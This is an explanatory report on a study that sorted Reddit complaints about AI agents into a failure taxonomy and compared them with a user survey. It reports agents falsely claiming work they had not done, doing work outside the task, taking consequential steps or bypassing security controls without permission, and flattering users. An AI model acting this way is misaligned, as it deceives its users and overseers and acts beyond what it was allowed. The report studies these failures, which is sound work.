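Benchmarks contain only the failures that their designers thought to test. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started from users' complaints instead. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded general grumbling and simple lack of ability. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into a taxonomy of 23 categories, called MANDATE. The table shows some of them:

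| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task warranted | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Stopped before the task was finished | 4.5% |
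| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Many of these failures don't depend on an underspecified request. An agent that ignores an explicit instruction or abandons an approved plan already had the information it needed. Doing work outside the task and taking consequential steps without permission are closer to the constraint gaps in AM-Bench, but the categories describe what the agent did, not how clear the request was. No category directly covers misread requests, and the closest, a plan the user did not expect, accounts for 1.8%. Users also won't post about misreadings they never discover.

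Benchmarks are poorly suited to studying the most common complaint, which is that agents run endlessly without achieving anything. AM-Bench ends a run after 300 seconds and EA-Bench after 100 actions, so neither can show an agent running uselessly all night. Mittal and colleagues searched the research literature and found only three papers on reducing endless runs, none of which tested agents working for a user.

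Over the 18 months, the group of complaints that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of reported failures. The share of the group that includes endless runs, wasted resources and early stopping grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by delegating longer tasks. This is plausible, but because the figures are shares of a total, one group's share can grow just because another kind of complaint has become rarer.

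### Why post counts do not measure prevalence

The 15.4% for endless runs is not an agent's chance of getting stuck, because nobody knows how many tasks people in these communities delegated without trouble. People choose what to post about, and they are more likely to describe something serious or strange than a small, familiar annoyance. The communities also lean towards programming. Communities about running models on one's own computer reported endless runs and related failures most often, perhaps because their setups are less stable. The language model that sorted the posts was usually right when it identified a failure, but in a check against human labels it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

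Mittal and colleagues compared the counts of Reddit reports with a survey of 73 experienced users. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. The ranking of categories by number of Reddit reports had almost no correlation with the ranking by participants' experience (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 participants asked about it said they had experienced it. When participants were asked to recall a failure before seeing any scenarios, none of them mentioned flattery.

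The survey is also limited because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they reported whether a failure had ever happened to them, not how often. For example, 11 of 17 respondents had experienced endless runs.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5. They thought they might also miss other serious failures, such as false reports of work and consequential steps taken without permission. Asking a question when the agent should have gone ahead scored only 1.93. These users, at least, would rather accept a needless question than have an agent take a risky step on its own.

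Unfamiliarity may explain part of that correlation. People who had not experienced a failure rated it as more serious than people who had, and those who thought it could happen to them also expected it to be harder to notice. Hidden failures also distort the answers, because people can report only what they noticed. Only 1 of 14 participants said an agent had exposed their information, but others may never have found out.

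Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of their proposals). One participant, whose agent had made changes beyond the task, began stating each task's scope explicitly and checking the actual changes "rather than trusting the agent's summary".
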